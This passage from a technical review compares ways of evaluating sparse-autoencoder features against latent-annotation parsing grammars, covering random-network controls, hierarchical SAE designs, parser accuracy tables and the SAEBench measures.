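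For the strongest activations, human accuracy rose to 78 percent. Someone who reads only the top passages therefore sees features where they are easiest to interpret. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of its activation range. If features only marked whether a property was present, a judge could only guess which passage was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B identified it in 51 percent of cases when four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. A feature can therefore respond to different things at different activation strengths, and a description based on the top passages will miss the difference.

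The intruders come from passages that activate other features, which are usually unrelated to the one being tested. The test can therefore show whether a feature is coherent, but not whether it differs from its nearest relatives, which is what matters in a hierarchy. The two determiner subcategories with identical top words, for example, could both do well against unrelated intruders.

### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

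All these tests measure whether a person or a model can recognize what a feature responds to in text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score also depends on what the network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token never had the same vector twice.

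They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can produce readable features because its weights turn the vector for a given word into roughly the same new vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for *Tuesday*, and "the word Tuesday" will be an accurate description of it. The readable features disappear when the noise control removes this consistency.

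Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, looking for a difference that the scores had missed. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features remained close to individual words. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained networks, but they stress that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing more. They also allow that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network does preserve the identity of words.

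*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a reply to Heap and colleagues that compares SAEs trained on a trained and a random version of Pythia-1B on several measures. The SAEs from the trained network were clearly better in tests with labelled concepts, such as predicting a text's topic from a few features. Those from the random network did no better than classifiers that read that network's activations directly. But the automated interpretability scores differed only slightly, although *SAEBench* used detection where Heap and colleagues had used fuzzing. The results therefore support the use of SAEs more than they support the use of this score.

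A classifier reading the activations directly was right 94 percent of the time on the trained network and 84 percent on the random one, so most of the information needed for these labels is present in the words themselves. A feature that predicts a labelled concept with 84 percent accuracy should therefore be compared with a random network, because comparing it with guessing would make the result look far better than it is.

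Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. These SAEs had an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high description score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned real features.

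The restriction is weaker than it looks, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions. More importantly, the restriction applies to the decoder, while the description score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7, so the score does respond to randomizing the part of the SAE that it measures. But it is little evidence of the direction a feature adds to the reconstruction, and therefore of the feature's effect on the network.

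None of this applies to the grammars in the same way. A grammar is a model of text, so a subcategory that groups *Oct.* with *Nov.* is the kind of result that grammar induction is meant to produce.

### Matching features to annotated concepts

Human labels can also provide the concepts in advance, so nobody has to write a description. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used text labelled with concepts to measure how much the distribution of a unit's activations differs between concepts. In Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, SAE features separated concepts better than the models' own neurons did. But neurons are a weak comparison, because in the *SAEBench* experiment, SAEs trained on a random network also had much better description scores than that network's raw activations.

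Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls in their study of image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One dataset contains photographs of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and the other contains everyday scenes with labeled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2, then looked for the features whose firing best matched each label.

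The method allows up to three features per label because of feature splitting. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and one feature fires on 60 of them and another on the remaining 40, with no false alarms. Separately, the two features have F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.57, but together they match the label perfectly. The method chooses the best feature, sets aside the images that feature covers, chooses the best feature for the rest, and stops when adding another no longer helps.

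Like many-to-one accuracy, this score rises with the number of candidates. Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained SAE matches the labels better as its dictionary grows. They therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score. The comparisons between learned subcategories and hand-made splits lacked this correction.

A feature may still match "striped belly" only because it detects a species that has one. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, and removed failed edits by hand. If an edit turns a solid belly into a spotted one, the features for "spotted" should switch on (+1) and the features for "solid" should switch off (−1). The score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones, so a perfect score is 2. For scenes, where the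 edits only remove objects, a perfect score is 1.

Untrained SAEs and random activations both scored close to zero on this test, and their matching scores were also clearly lower than those of trained SAEs. Klotz and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on three measures that other researchers use. One measure barely differed between them, another differed on only one of the two datasets, and the untrained SAE scored higher on the third.

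The edits also showed that features can match the labels better while responding less reliably to the things the labels name. This happened as SAEs got wider. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the response to edits eventually declined with width in three of the four SAE designs, while matching continued to improve or levelled off. One design, JumpReLU, showed no severe decline on either dataset. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not transfer to language models, whose SAEs often have tens of thousands of features.

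This method also depends on labels, so a feature for a real property that nobody annotated cannot score well. All the SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on the labels. The method is best at checking features that someone already believes represent a particular concept.

### Habits to drop and controls to adopt

Researchers should stop treating a few top words or passages as a feature's meaning, and stop illustrating a method with examples chosen for clarity. A random sample takes up no more space. It should include weak activations, strong activations, and units that nobody could name. Researchers who count matches with a list of known distinctions should also report how many matches chance would produce.

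When an intruder test is used to check a hierarchy, the intruder should come from a sibling feature. To test whether "letters in base64" and "digits in base64" are separate features, a judge should see four passages that activate one and a fifth that activates only the other. The same test would work on a grammar, with four sentences containing a DT-0 and one containing a DT-8. If people can't find the intruder, the split may still help the model, but nobody should call it a readable distinction.

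Which random control to use depends on the claim. The ones tested so far remove different things:

| Control | What is random | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained SAE on a trained network | Every feature | Label matching clearly lower, response to edits near zero |
| Frozen encoder | What makes each feature fire, apart from its threshold | About 30 percent of descriptions score above 0.7 |
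| Nearly frozen decoder | Most of each feature's direction | Description score 0.88 instead of 0.90 |
| SAE trained on a random network | The network's weights | Description scores overlap in the largest model |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | The link between a word and its vector | Description score near chance |

An untrained SAE is the right control for the claim that SAE training found a concept. The claim that the network learned the concept requires a random network as a control, ideally with a check that the feature recurs across seeds, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a random GPT-2 still get good descriptions but are not reproducible. For a grammar, it is enough to split each category at random into parts of the same sizes as the learned ones and see whether readers who don't know which split is which prefer the learned parts.

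Edited pairs would work in both fields, and they are easier to make for text than for images. Petrov and colleagues' grammar has one subcategory of possessive noun phrase for people and countries and another for organizations. If that interpretation of the subcategories is right, changing *Japan's exports* to *Toyota's exports* in the same sentence should shift probability from the first to the second. The same edit should switch off an SAE feature that supposedly represents countries and leave features for unrelated properties unchanged.

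## Comparisons of models with and without a built-in hierarchy

Tests of single splits don't show whether a hierarchy as a whole improves a model. To find out, researchers train one model with a hierarchy and one without, and compare the two. The parsing results give an early reason to doubt that, when the hierarchical model does better, the language or the network is itself organized hierarchically.

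### Two routes to the same grammar

A grammar with sixteen subcategories per category can be trained with all sixteen at once (flat training), as Matsuzaki and colleagues did, or by gradual splitting, which doubles the number of subcategories in each of four rounds. Petrov and colleagues compared the two methods, which are identical for two subcategories. With four subcategories, gradual splitting reached an F1 of 83.7 and flat training reached 83.2. With sixteen, the scores were 88.4 and 87.3.

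If no splits are merged, gradual splitting and flat training produce grammars with the same rules and the same adjustable probabilities. The tree of splits only determines where EM starts in each round and has no role in the finished grammar. Flat training could in principle find any grammar that gradual splitting finds, but in practice it stops at a lower peak of the likelihood. Petrov and colleagues expected this because the possible interactions between subcategories multiply as their number grows. The better result from gradual splitting therefore shows that the hierarchy helps EM search, but it is only weak evidence about English.

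If gradual splitting works by aiding the search, it should help less when the search is easier. *Better Informed Training of Latent Syntactic Features* (Dreyer and Eisner, 2006) started from a treebank whose labels already recorded each node's parent and a neighbouring sibling. Training with two subcategories and then splitting them into four gave an F1 of 86.27, while training with four directly gave 86.39. Dreyer and Eisner had observed that the richer labels already divide the categories sensibly, so that "EM has less work to do". The conflict with Petrov's result is small, because his gain at four subcategories was only half a point and the two teams also parsed their test sentences differently. But the results fit the idea that splitting in stages aids the search.

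Choosing which categories to split did help. Dreyer and Eisner first trained a grammar with two subcategories per category, then split again only the categories whose two halves differed more than average in how they expanded. This grammar scored 86.43 with 789,279 free parameters, while splitting every category into four scored 86.39 with 1,120,232. Their criterion compares only what the halves contain, not where they occur. It would therefore favour a split between pronouns and full noun phrases even if both were equally common as subjects and objects. The merge test would find no loss from merging them in that case.

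### A record of splits is not a taxonomy

Gradual splitting produces a tree that looks like a classification, and determiners are the usual example. Petrov and colleagues describe the split among determiners other than articles as one between demonstratives and quantifiers. But judging by the words they list, the division looks more like one between singular and plural. One side has *this*, *that*, *another* and *each*, and the other has *some*, *all*, *both*, *these* and *those*, which puts the demonstratives *these* and *those* with the quantifiers.

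The program also split the articles imperfectly. When it first separated definite from indefinite articles, *the* still made up 19 percent of the indefinite class. Another round of splitting reduced this to 3 percent. A statistical split can easily produce such a mixed class partway through, though no taxonomy of determiners would include one.

The order of the splits probably reflects how much each distinction helped to predict these particular trees. Among prepositions and conjunctions, for example, the program first separated subordinators like *that* from true prepositions, and later separated prepositions that modify nouns from those that mostly modify verbs. Klein and Manning had also marked the demonstratives by hand and left out the finer determiner splits, so an early split may well be an important one. But the program always splits a category in two, so if a category has three equally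 distinct kinds, two of them must share a branch until a later split, and that branch need not correspond to a real grouping.

### Adding linguistic structure to the grammar

Dreyer and Eisner also tried to build in an idea from many theories of grammar, that a phrase passes properties such as number and tense to its parts. For example, a plural noun phrase needs a plural noun and a determiner that agrees with it. In their restricted model, a node's hidden annotation is either a copy of its parent's or independent of it. For each rule, the model learns how often the parent's annotation passes to the head (the main word or phrase), to the other child, to both, or to neither.

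This saves many parameters. If every category has L subcategories, an ordinary latent-annotation grammar needs L³ versions of each rule with two children, while the restricted model needs about L. Dreyer and Eisner hoped to use the saved parameters for finer distinctions. They trained a restricted model with 80 subcategories per category, which had slightly fewer parameters than an ordinary one with 8. The restricted model reached an F1 of 83.5, compared with 85.2 for the ordinary one. On the treebank with richer labels, the ordinary model still scored higher, but the gap was smaller (86.39 to 86.05).

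The restricted model learned something like grammatical number. With two subcategories, 21 percent of the noun phrases in one were plural and 41 percent in the other, compared with 30 and 39 percent in the ordinary grammar. Noun phrases also tended to pass this annotation to both children, as agreement requires. The restricted model still parsed worse than the ordinary grammar, even though its distinction was more recognizable. Giving each node two separate annotations, which is even closer to linguistic practice, lowered F1 from 84.7 to 83.7 with about the same number of parameters.

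*Training Factored PCFGs with Expectation Propagation* (Hall and Klein, 2012) had more success with separate annotations. Hall and Klein point out that a noun phrase that is definite, possessive and inside a verb phrase would normally get one label for the whole combination, with its own rule probabilities. They instead gave each node several annotations side by side, each with its own small grammar, and multiplied the grammars' scores.

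Eight yes-or-no annotations have 256 combinations. A single grammar over these combinations would need 256³, or almost 17 million, versions of each rule with two children. Eight separate grammars need 8 versions each, or 64 in all. Parsing with the full product would require all the combinations again, so the program uses one grammar in full at a time. It replaces the other seven with a summary of the weight they give each plain treebank rule at each position in the sentence, then updates the summary and moves to the next grammar. Because the grammars are trained together, each can focus on the others' errors. The sixteen grammars in Petrov's product were trained separately, so they could not specialise in this way.

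With eight hidden annotations, Hall and Klein's parser reached an F1 of 88.4 on all sentences and 89.7 on sentences of up to 40 words. It beat the best comparable parser while using about a hundredth of the parameters. The original split-merge grammar, trained by a different method, had scored higher on the shorter sentences, at 90.2. Adding hand-made annotations and head words to Hall and Klein's parser raised its score on all sentences to 89.4.

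The structure that helped here let distinctions cut across one another rather than nest in a hierarchy. SAE features can already do this, which is a reason to wonder whether trees are the right structure to add to SAEs.

### How SAE designs create parents and children

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't arrange its features into parents and children. Designers have added this hierarchy in several ways, and the meaning of "parent" varies among them.

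Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, only encourage a hierarchy. In the version that Grandien and colleagues trained, the first 96 features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 288, and so on up to 6,144. The early features have to be useful without the later ones, so they tend to be general.

The theory section's example shows why this discourages absorption. On the word *short*, the activation vector is *g* + *s*, where *g* stands for "starts with S" and *s* for the word itself. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for *g* only. Its squared error on *short* is 1 if the general feature fires and 2 if it stays silent, so a gap in the general feature now increases the error. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an absorption score of 12.7 for a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 51.4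 for an ordinary one (lower is better). The design does not link particular features, so researchers have to find the links afterwards.

Matching pursuit SAEs, from Costa and colleagues in 2025, activate features one at a time. The SAE picks the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. The hope is that broad features come first and refinements follow. On image representations from the model CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found that this design left 6.1 percent of the variance unexplained, against 11.0 percent for a TopK SAE. But if the dictionary contains a combined entry for *g* + *s*, that entry is the best match for *short*, and subtracting it leaves nothing for the "starts with S" feature to match. This may be why Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found more absorption and splitting in matching pursuit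 SAEs than in TopK SAEs.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the H-SAE, which puts the hierarchy into the network itself. The design builds on earlier evidence that language models represent *corgi* as a vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 subfeatures. The small SAE runs only when the top-level feature is active, and it keeps only its strongest subfeature. A top-level feature therefore has at most one active subfeature at a time, much as a noun phrase in a grammar has one subcategory.

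Muchane and colleagues report that their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) reconstructs better and shows less absorption than a standard SAE. The better reconstruction is unsurprising, because an H-SAE with the same number of top-level features has many more features in total. They also compared the eight strongest features on the last word of an English text with those on the last word of its French translation. On average, the two sets shared about 3.8 features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE (reported as differences of 8.4 and 9.8 out of a possible 16). They support the claim that the H-SAE learns a meaningful hierarchy with selected examples, such as a "marriage" feature with subfeatures for engagement and divorce.

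Tree SAEs also let a child fire only when its parent does, but they allow more than two levels and can change a child's parent during training. Cao and colleagues move features that have stopped firing to parents that have accumulated a lot of reconstruction error, where there is still something to learn, rather than assigning children by similarity of meaning. Each level, together with the levels above it, must reconstruct the activations. Siblings fired together less than 3 percent of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. The rigid structure left many features unused.

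The HSAE, despite its name, is a different design from the H-SAE. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048 to 16,384 features. Every 5,000 steps, each feature takes as its parent the most similar feature in the next smaller SAE, except for the least similar 20 percent, which remain without one. A penalty then pulls the parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's contributions:

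‖f_parent − Σ f_child‖²

During training, the HSAE also occasionally replaces a parent with its children when computing the reconstruction. The children together stand in for the parent, whereas in the H-SAE and the Tree SAE a child adds detail to its parent. This makes the HSAE the closest of these designs to a split-merge grammar.

Luo and colleagues compared the tokens on which a parent feature fired with those on which at least one of its children fired. The distance between the two patterns was 21.3 with the penalty and 29.7 without it. Because the penalty encourages nearly the same match, this mostly confirms that the penalty works. A test of absorption, on which higher scores are better, provides more independent evidence. The widest of the four SAEs scored 0.922, against 0.844 for a separately trained SAE of the same width. At the narrowest width, the scores were almost equal.

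### Features that fire together without belonging together

Researchers usually find parents in a trained SAE by looking for features that are active whenever a more specific one is. Cao and colleagues argue that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. One of their SAEs had a feature for expressions of time, such as *today*, *morning* and the days of the week. By the usual test, it had three children. Two responded to more specific expressions of time, but the third responded to political words such as *Republican* and *Democrat*. It passed the test because the time feature also fired, very weakly, on those words.

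Another feature had no discernible meaning and was active on 20 percent of all tokens. For many clearly interpretable features, it was active almost every time they were. Its high frequency alone would produce an overlap of only about 20 percent, so the overlap wasn't due to chance, but it still didn't make the feature a sensible parent.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a probe to detect when the child is active, which gives a direction d* for the child's concept. The score of a pair is the smaller of two similarities:

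min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

The score is high only if both features help reconstruct the concept. The political feature failed this test as a child of the time feature, and the other two passed. The new condition isn't enough without the old one, because a feature for number prefixes such as *Mon* and *Poly* matched the direction for *Monday* better than the time feature did. By this measure, Tree SAEs contained substantially more valid pairs than the other designs, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some links in their trees still violate the condition.

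A search based on joint activity can also miss real parents. When a child feature has completely absorbed its parent, it is active in the parent's place, so the two are never active together and the search finds no link.

### The case for graphs

A tree allows each feature only one parent. Shen and colleagues object that many concepts refine several broader ones at once. Their adaptive graph SAE lets a feature have any number of parents, or none. For each feature, the program evaluates candidate parents as whole sets, including the empty set. When the child is active, all the parents in a set must usually be active too, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve. A set must perform better than its own subsets and competing sets by a margin. The program then uses the resulting graph to adjust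 the features, builds a new graph from them, and repeats both steps until the graph and the features change little.

Their best example is a feature for appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents respond to appeals courts, to words like *appeal*, and to the parties in a case. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. A tree could keep only one of these parents, and the best single parent matched the child's contribution with a score of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the best pair and 0.55 for all three.

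On a less flattering reading of the same numbers, a feature that fires almost exactly when three others fire together may be just a combination of them, like the "blue square" features that Leask and colleagues attribute to the sparsity penalty. The child wasn't wholly redundant, since it lowered the reconstruction error a little further, by about 6 percent of the total. But the graph is equally consistent with "appellant" being a concept of the network's own or a shortcut that lets the SAE use fewer active features.

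Shen and colleagues also use the graph to repair absorption by moving the part of a child's direction that its parents share back into the parents' activations. Suppose the entry for *short* points along (*g* + *s*)/√2 and is active at 1.41. The repair leaves activations of 1 for *g* and 1 for *s* and doesn't change the reconstruction. Applying it once to a finished SAE lowered the absorption rate from 42 to 28 percent. The parents must be identified first, and finding them depends on joint activity, which may be why so much absorption remained.

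One test of the parent-child links used an artificial dataset with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The adaptive graph SAE recovered every feature's parents. The HSAE and the Tree SAE each found the right parent for only two of the eight features that had one. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly, although it contained no links. The test suited the adaptive graph SAE, because a child in the dataset could be active only if all its parents were, which is close to the pattern that SAE is designed to find.

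Gemma-2-2B has no known correct hierarchy to compare against. Shen and colleagues instead checked whether each link made good predictions on new activations, whether the child added anything to its parents, and whether a language model rated the relation as sensible. The language model was given descriptions of the features but was not told which design had produced the relation.

| Design | Single-parent links judged sensible | All links that passed every check |
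|---|---|---|
| Adaptive graph SAE | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added afterwards | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| HSAE | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, links forming a graph | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 23.3% | 18.8% |

The adaptive graph SAE chooses its links by criteria that resemble the first two checks, which partly explains its lead in the last column. It also has few links, and a design that links only the most certain cases will look more reliable. Only 23 percent of its features had a parent, compared with 80 percent of the features below the top level of Luo and colleagues' HSAE.

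In the second row of the table, an ordinary SAE, trained with no hierarchy and linked afterwards by a careful search, had more sensible single-parent links than three designs with a hierarchical objective. How the links are chosen seems to matter at least as much as whether the model was trained with a hierarchy. Another comparison, which held the features fixed, supports this. The share of multi-parent relations that predicted new activations well rose from 35 to 66 percent when complete parent sets were chosen instead of separate links.

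### Seven requirements, tested on images

Each new design had come with its own evaluation, so Grandien and colleagues wanted a common standard. They derived seven requirements from older work on taxonomies and semantic networks and from recent work on SAEs. None of their measures needs a human-made hierarchy.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Features are coherent | How alike the images are that activate a feature |
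| Parents are more general | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | How alike the top images of a parent's children are |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as strong | How often its activation matches or exceeds the child's when both are active |
| Parents are often refined | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
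| Activations rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE on representations from three image encoders. The six were a TopK SAE, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, a design that penalizes groups of features to different degrees, a matching pursuit SAE, and an H-SAE. The study used no text and did not include the HSAE, the Tree SAE or the adaptive graph SAE. The H-SAE has built-in links between parent and child features. For the others, the researchers linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90 percent of the cases where the child was active, weighted by the child's activation. They then removed very small groups, parents with a suspiciously large number of children, and links that skipped a level.

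Most of the hierarchies were shallow. On CLIP, only 80 of the 2,120 linked features in the TopK SAE were at the third level or below, and only 2 of about 1,000 in the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries. The other Matryoshka SAE, which keeps one dictionary but has to reconstruct the input with different numbers of active features, had 1,147 features at those levels. Some of this depth may consist of near-duplicates, because about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as one of their siblings, and children were clearly more specific than parents only near the top.

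The plain TopK SAE did well on generality and on the similarity of siblings, although nothing in its training refers to a hierarchy. But its child features were seldom active alongside their parents, and the activation strengths of parent and child were inconsistent. The matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction of the six, but it had no hierarchy on CLIP because no pair of features passed the test for a link.

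In the H-SAE, by contrast, parents and children were active together, as the design requires, but the features were hardly more coherent than random sets of images. The parent was more general than the child in almost none of the links, compared with the half expected by chance. In one example, the parent responded to environmental scenes and pollution, but its children had no recognizable connection to it, and one child had no recognizable theme at all.

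This result calls for caution because the measure treats a feature as general if its images are varied, so it cannot distinguish a general feature from an incoherent one. The measure works when the categories are coherent. In ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, it rated the parent class as more general than the child in 94 percent of links. In the H-SAE, the children were mostly incoherent and therefore counted as more general than their parents. Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to the quality of the children. They also tested the design on images, while Muchane and colleagues developed it for text. Still, the finding shows that an SAE can fully satisfy a built-in hierarchy even when the children are meaningless.

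All the designs that formed hierarchies showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which parent and child are both active but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. The correlation between the two was positive on average for every design, but negative in a substantial number of each design's families. Chanin and colleagues had seen similar weak firing in simulation. Forcing a parent to be active does not prevent soft absorption, because a very small activation satisfies the rule.

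### Whether better performance shows that the hierarchy is real

A built-in hierarchy can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the structure of what it models. In the grammars, the hierarchy led EM to a better local maximum. In Matryoshka SAEs, requiring a small dictionary to work alone counteracts a fault in the usual objective. In H-SAEs, the hierarchy comes with extra features. These are good reasons to use a built-in hierarchy, but all of them could hold even if the network does not contain the tree that the model learns.

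An SAE can also reconstruct its data well without a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE reconstructed the artificial data perfectly without any links, and the best reconstruction of images came from the design whose features formed no hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues found that the pattern of results depended much more on the SAE design than on the image encoder. Different designs trained on the same activations produced hierarchies of different depths, which is evidence that SAEs do not simply recover a hierarchy already in the network.

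A false hierarchy might be expected to reduce the variance a model explains. The HSAE explained 71.0 percent of the variance at its widest level, against 71.2 percent for a separately trained SAE, so its tree made almost no difference. This is weak evidence that the activations are compatible with such a tree, because a wide dictionary can satisfy many constraints with little loss, as happened with the H-SAE's meaningless children on images.

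Better performance is therefore poor evidence that a hierarchy is real, but two controls would strengthen it. Researchers could give an HSAE fixed random links and keep the same penalty. If absorption fell just as far, the particular tree would not explain the improvement. They could also train an HSAE on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with ordinary SAEs. Any gain there could not come from something the network had learned.

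Links that nobody would have designed are more persuasive than a gain in the average score. In one SAE trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a parent with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. No taxonomy of objects would group these, but CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and the word *pool* connects them. The grouping makes sense as a fact about the network, and one could test it by replacing *pool* with *billiards* in the captions, retraining CLIP, and checking whether billiard tables still share a parent with the other two.

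## Performance on tasks as evidence that the categories are good

Better performance may be weak evidence that a hierarchy is real, but parsing researchers relied on it for most other decisions. They trained on one part of the Wall Street Journal treebank, tuned settings on other parts, and kept a section of about 2,400 sentences for the final test. The scoring program ignored subcategories such as NP-3, so people's opinions of them could not affect the score, and researchers could use the same test for parsers without subcategories.

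### The 2006 parser and its rivals

The strongest rivals in 2006 were lexicalized parsers. These attach the main word of each phrase to its label, so a verb phrase built around *said* has different probabilities from one built around *rose*. Petrov and colleagues compared their split-merge parser with two lexicalized parsers and two earlier parsers that split categories. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

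| Parser | Up to 40 words | All sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and Manning, split by hand | 86.9 / 85.7 | 86.3 / 85.1 |
| Matsuzaki and colleagues, flat training | 86.6 / 86.7 | 86.1 / 86.0 |
| Collins, lexicalized | 88.7 / 88.5 | 88.3 / 88.1 |
| Charniak and Johnson, lexicalized | 90.1 / 90.1 | 89.5 / 89.6 |
| Petrov and colleagues, split-merge | 90.3 / 90.0 | 89.8 / 89.6 |

The split-merge parser has an F1 of 90.2 on the shorter sentences and 89.7 on all sentences. It leads Charniak and Johnson's parser by about 0.15 points when both are scored on the same sentences. Comparing its 90.2 with their score on all sentences would inflate the lead to more than half a point. The sixteen grammars that Petrov later trained differed by up to 0.8 points because of the random seed alone, so the two parsers are best treated as tied.

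The lead over the other category-splitting parsers is much larger. On the shorter sentences, the split-merge grammar made 27 percent fewer errors than the grammar of Matsuzaki and colleagues. But Charniak and Johnson's full system also had a second stage, which reranked candidate trees using information that a context-free grammar cannot represent. Petrov later listed the full system at 91.8 and 91.2 on all sentences, so the 2006 comparison seems to include only the first stage.

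### Other text and other languages

A grammar might score well on the *Wall Street Journal* by learning the habits of one newspaper. Petrov's 2010 paper tests for this with parsers trained on the *Journal* and run on the Brown corpus, a broader collection of American prose. The F1 of a single split-merge grammar fell from about 90.2 to 83.9, while that of Charniak's lexicalized parser (2000) fell from 89.7 to 82.9. The subcategories thus lost slightly less of their value on unfamiliar text than the word-based probabilities did.

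Results for other languages are evidence about the training procedure, since each language gets its own subcategories. A single split-merge grammar trained on 18,602 German sentences reached an F1 of about 80, and a later version reached 80.7. The German treebank is less than half the size of the English one and has different labels, so we can't conclude from the lower German scores that the method suits German less well.

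### Learning from the parser's own output

In self-training, a parser analyses new sentences, and researchers then train a new parser on the resulting trees together with the treebank. Huang, Harper and Petrov (2010), in *Self-training with Products of Latent Variable Grammars*, used about 1.8 million newspaper sentences without trees, divided into ten equal sets. They parsed one set, trained ten new grammars on the result, and compared them with ten grammars trained on the treebank alone. The table gives the average F1 of a single grammar on the development sentences:

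| Training data | Six rounds of splitting | Seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank only | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| Treebank and trees from the best single grammar | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Treebank and trees from a product of ten grammars | 91.4 | 91.7 |

The extra trees contained the parser's mistakes and no new human judgements, yet they improved every grammar. The seventh round lowered the score with the treebank alone but raised it with the extra trees. Six rounds were therefore the limit for a treebank of 40,000 sentences, and the number of subcategories at that point does not show how many kinds of phrase English has.

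On test sentences of all lengths, the best single grammar scored 91.6. Huang and colleagues also trained ten grammars on ten different sets of parsed sentences and multiplied their predictions, which gave 92.5. The method also worked on broadcast news transcripts after retraining on a mixture of news transcripts and the *Journal*, raising the best single grammar's score on development sentences from 87.1 to 89.2.

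### How the record of splits made parsing faster

A parser must consider every symbol that might cover each stretch of words in a sentence, which is slow with a thousand symbols. Petrov and colleagues therefore parsed each sentence with the unsplit grammar first. If that grammar gave a category such as PP (prepositional phrase) a probability below e⁻⁸ (about 1 in 3,000) for some stretch of words, the full parser ignored every subcategory of it there. Lowering the threshold to e⁻¹⁵ (about 1 in 3 million) raised F1 from 89.03 to 89.16 but made parsing sixteen times slower.

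Later versions used the whole history of splits, deriving a coarser grammar for each level of the hierarchy and parsing with each in turn, from coarse to fine. They considered a subcategory only where the broader one it came from was probable enough. By 2010, the first pass with the unsplit grammar took nearly half the total parsing time, even though that grammar is tiny compared with the final one.

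The parser made practical use of the hierarchy without anyone having to understand it. This also tested the hierarchy a little, because if the broad subcategories had poorly predicted where the narrow ones could occur, the parser would have discarded correct trees and F1 would have dropped. The H-SAE uses its hierarchy similarly, running a small SAE only if the feature above it is active.

### Equal scores from different categories

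We can't identify the right subcategories from parsing accuracy, because Petrov's sixteen grammars used different ones and scored about the same. The tie in F1 with Charniak and Johnson's parser shows this even more clearly, because that parser describes English very differently, distinguishing between noun phrases mainly through words.

The score also depended partly on how the parser chose a tree. Petrov and colleagues chose the tree expected to contain the most correct rules. When they instead took the most probable annotated tree, the same grammar, with the same subcategories, scored about a point lower. Accuracy was good evidence for a whole parser and its training procedure, but little evidence about any one category.

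### Eight measures for SAEs

*SAEBench* was an attempt to give SAE research a common test. Its developers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They scored them on eight measures:

| Measure | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
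| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a description where a feature fires |
| Sparse probing | One or a few features are enough to predict a labelled concept |
| Absorption | The main features for a first letter carry that information themselves |
| RAVEL | Changing some features alters one fact about a city or person and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not other knowledge |
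| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
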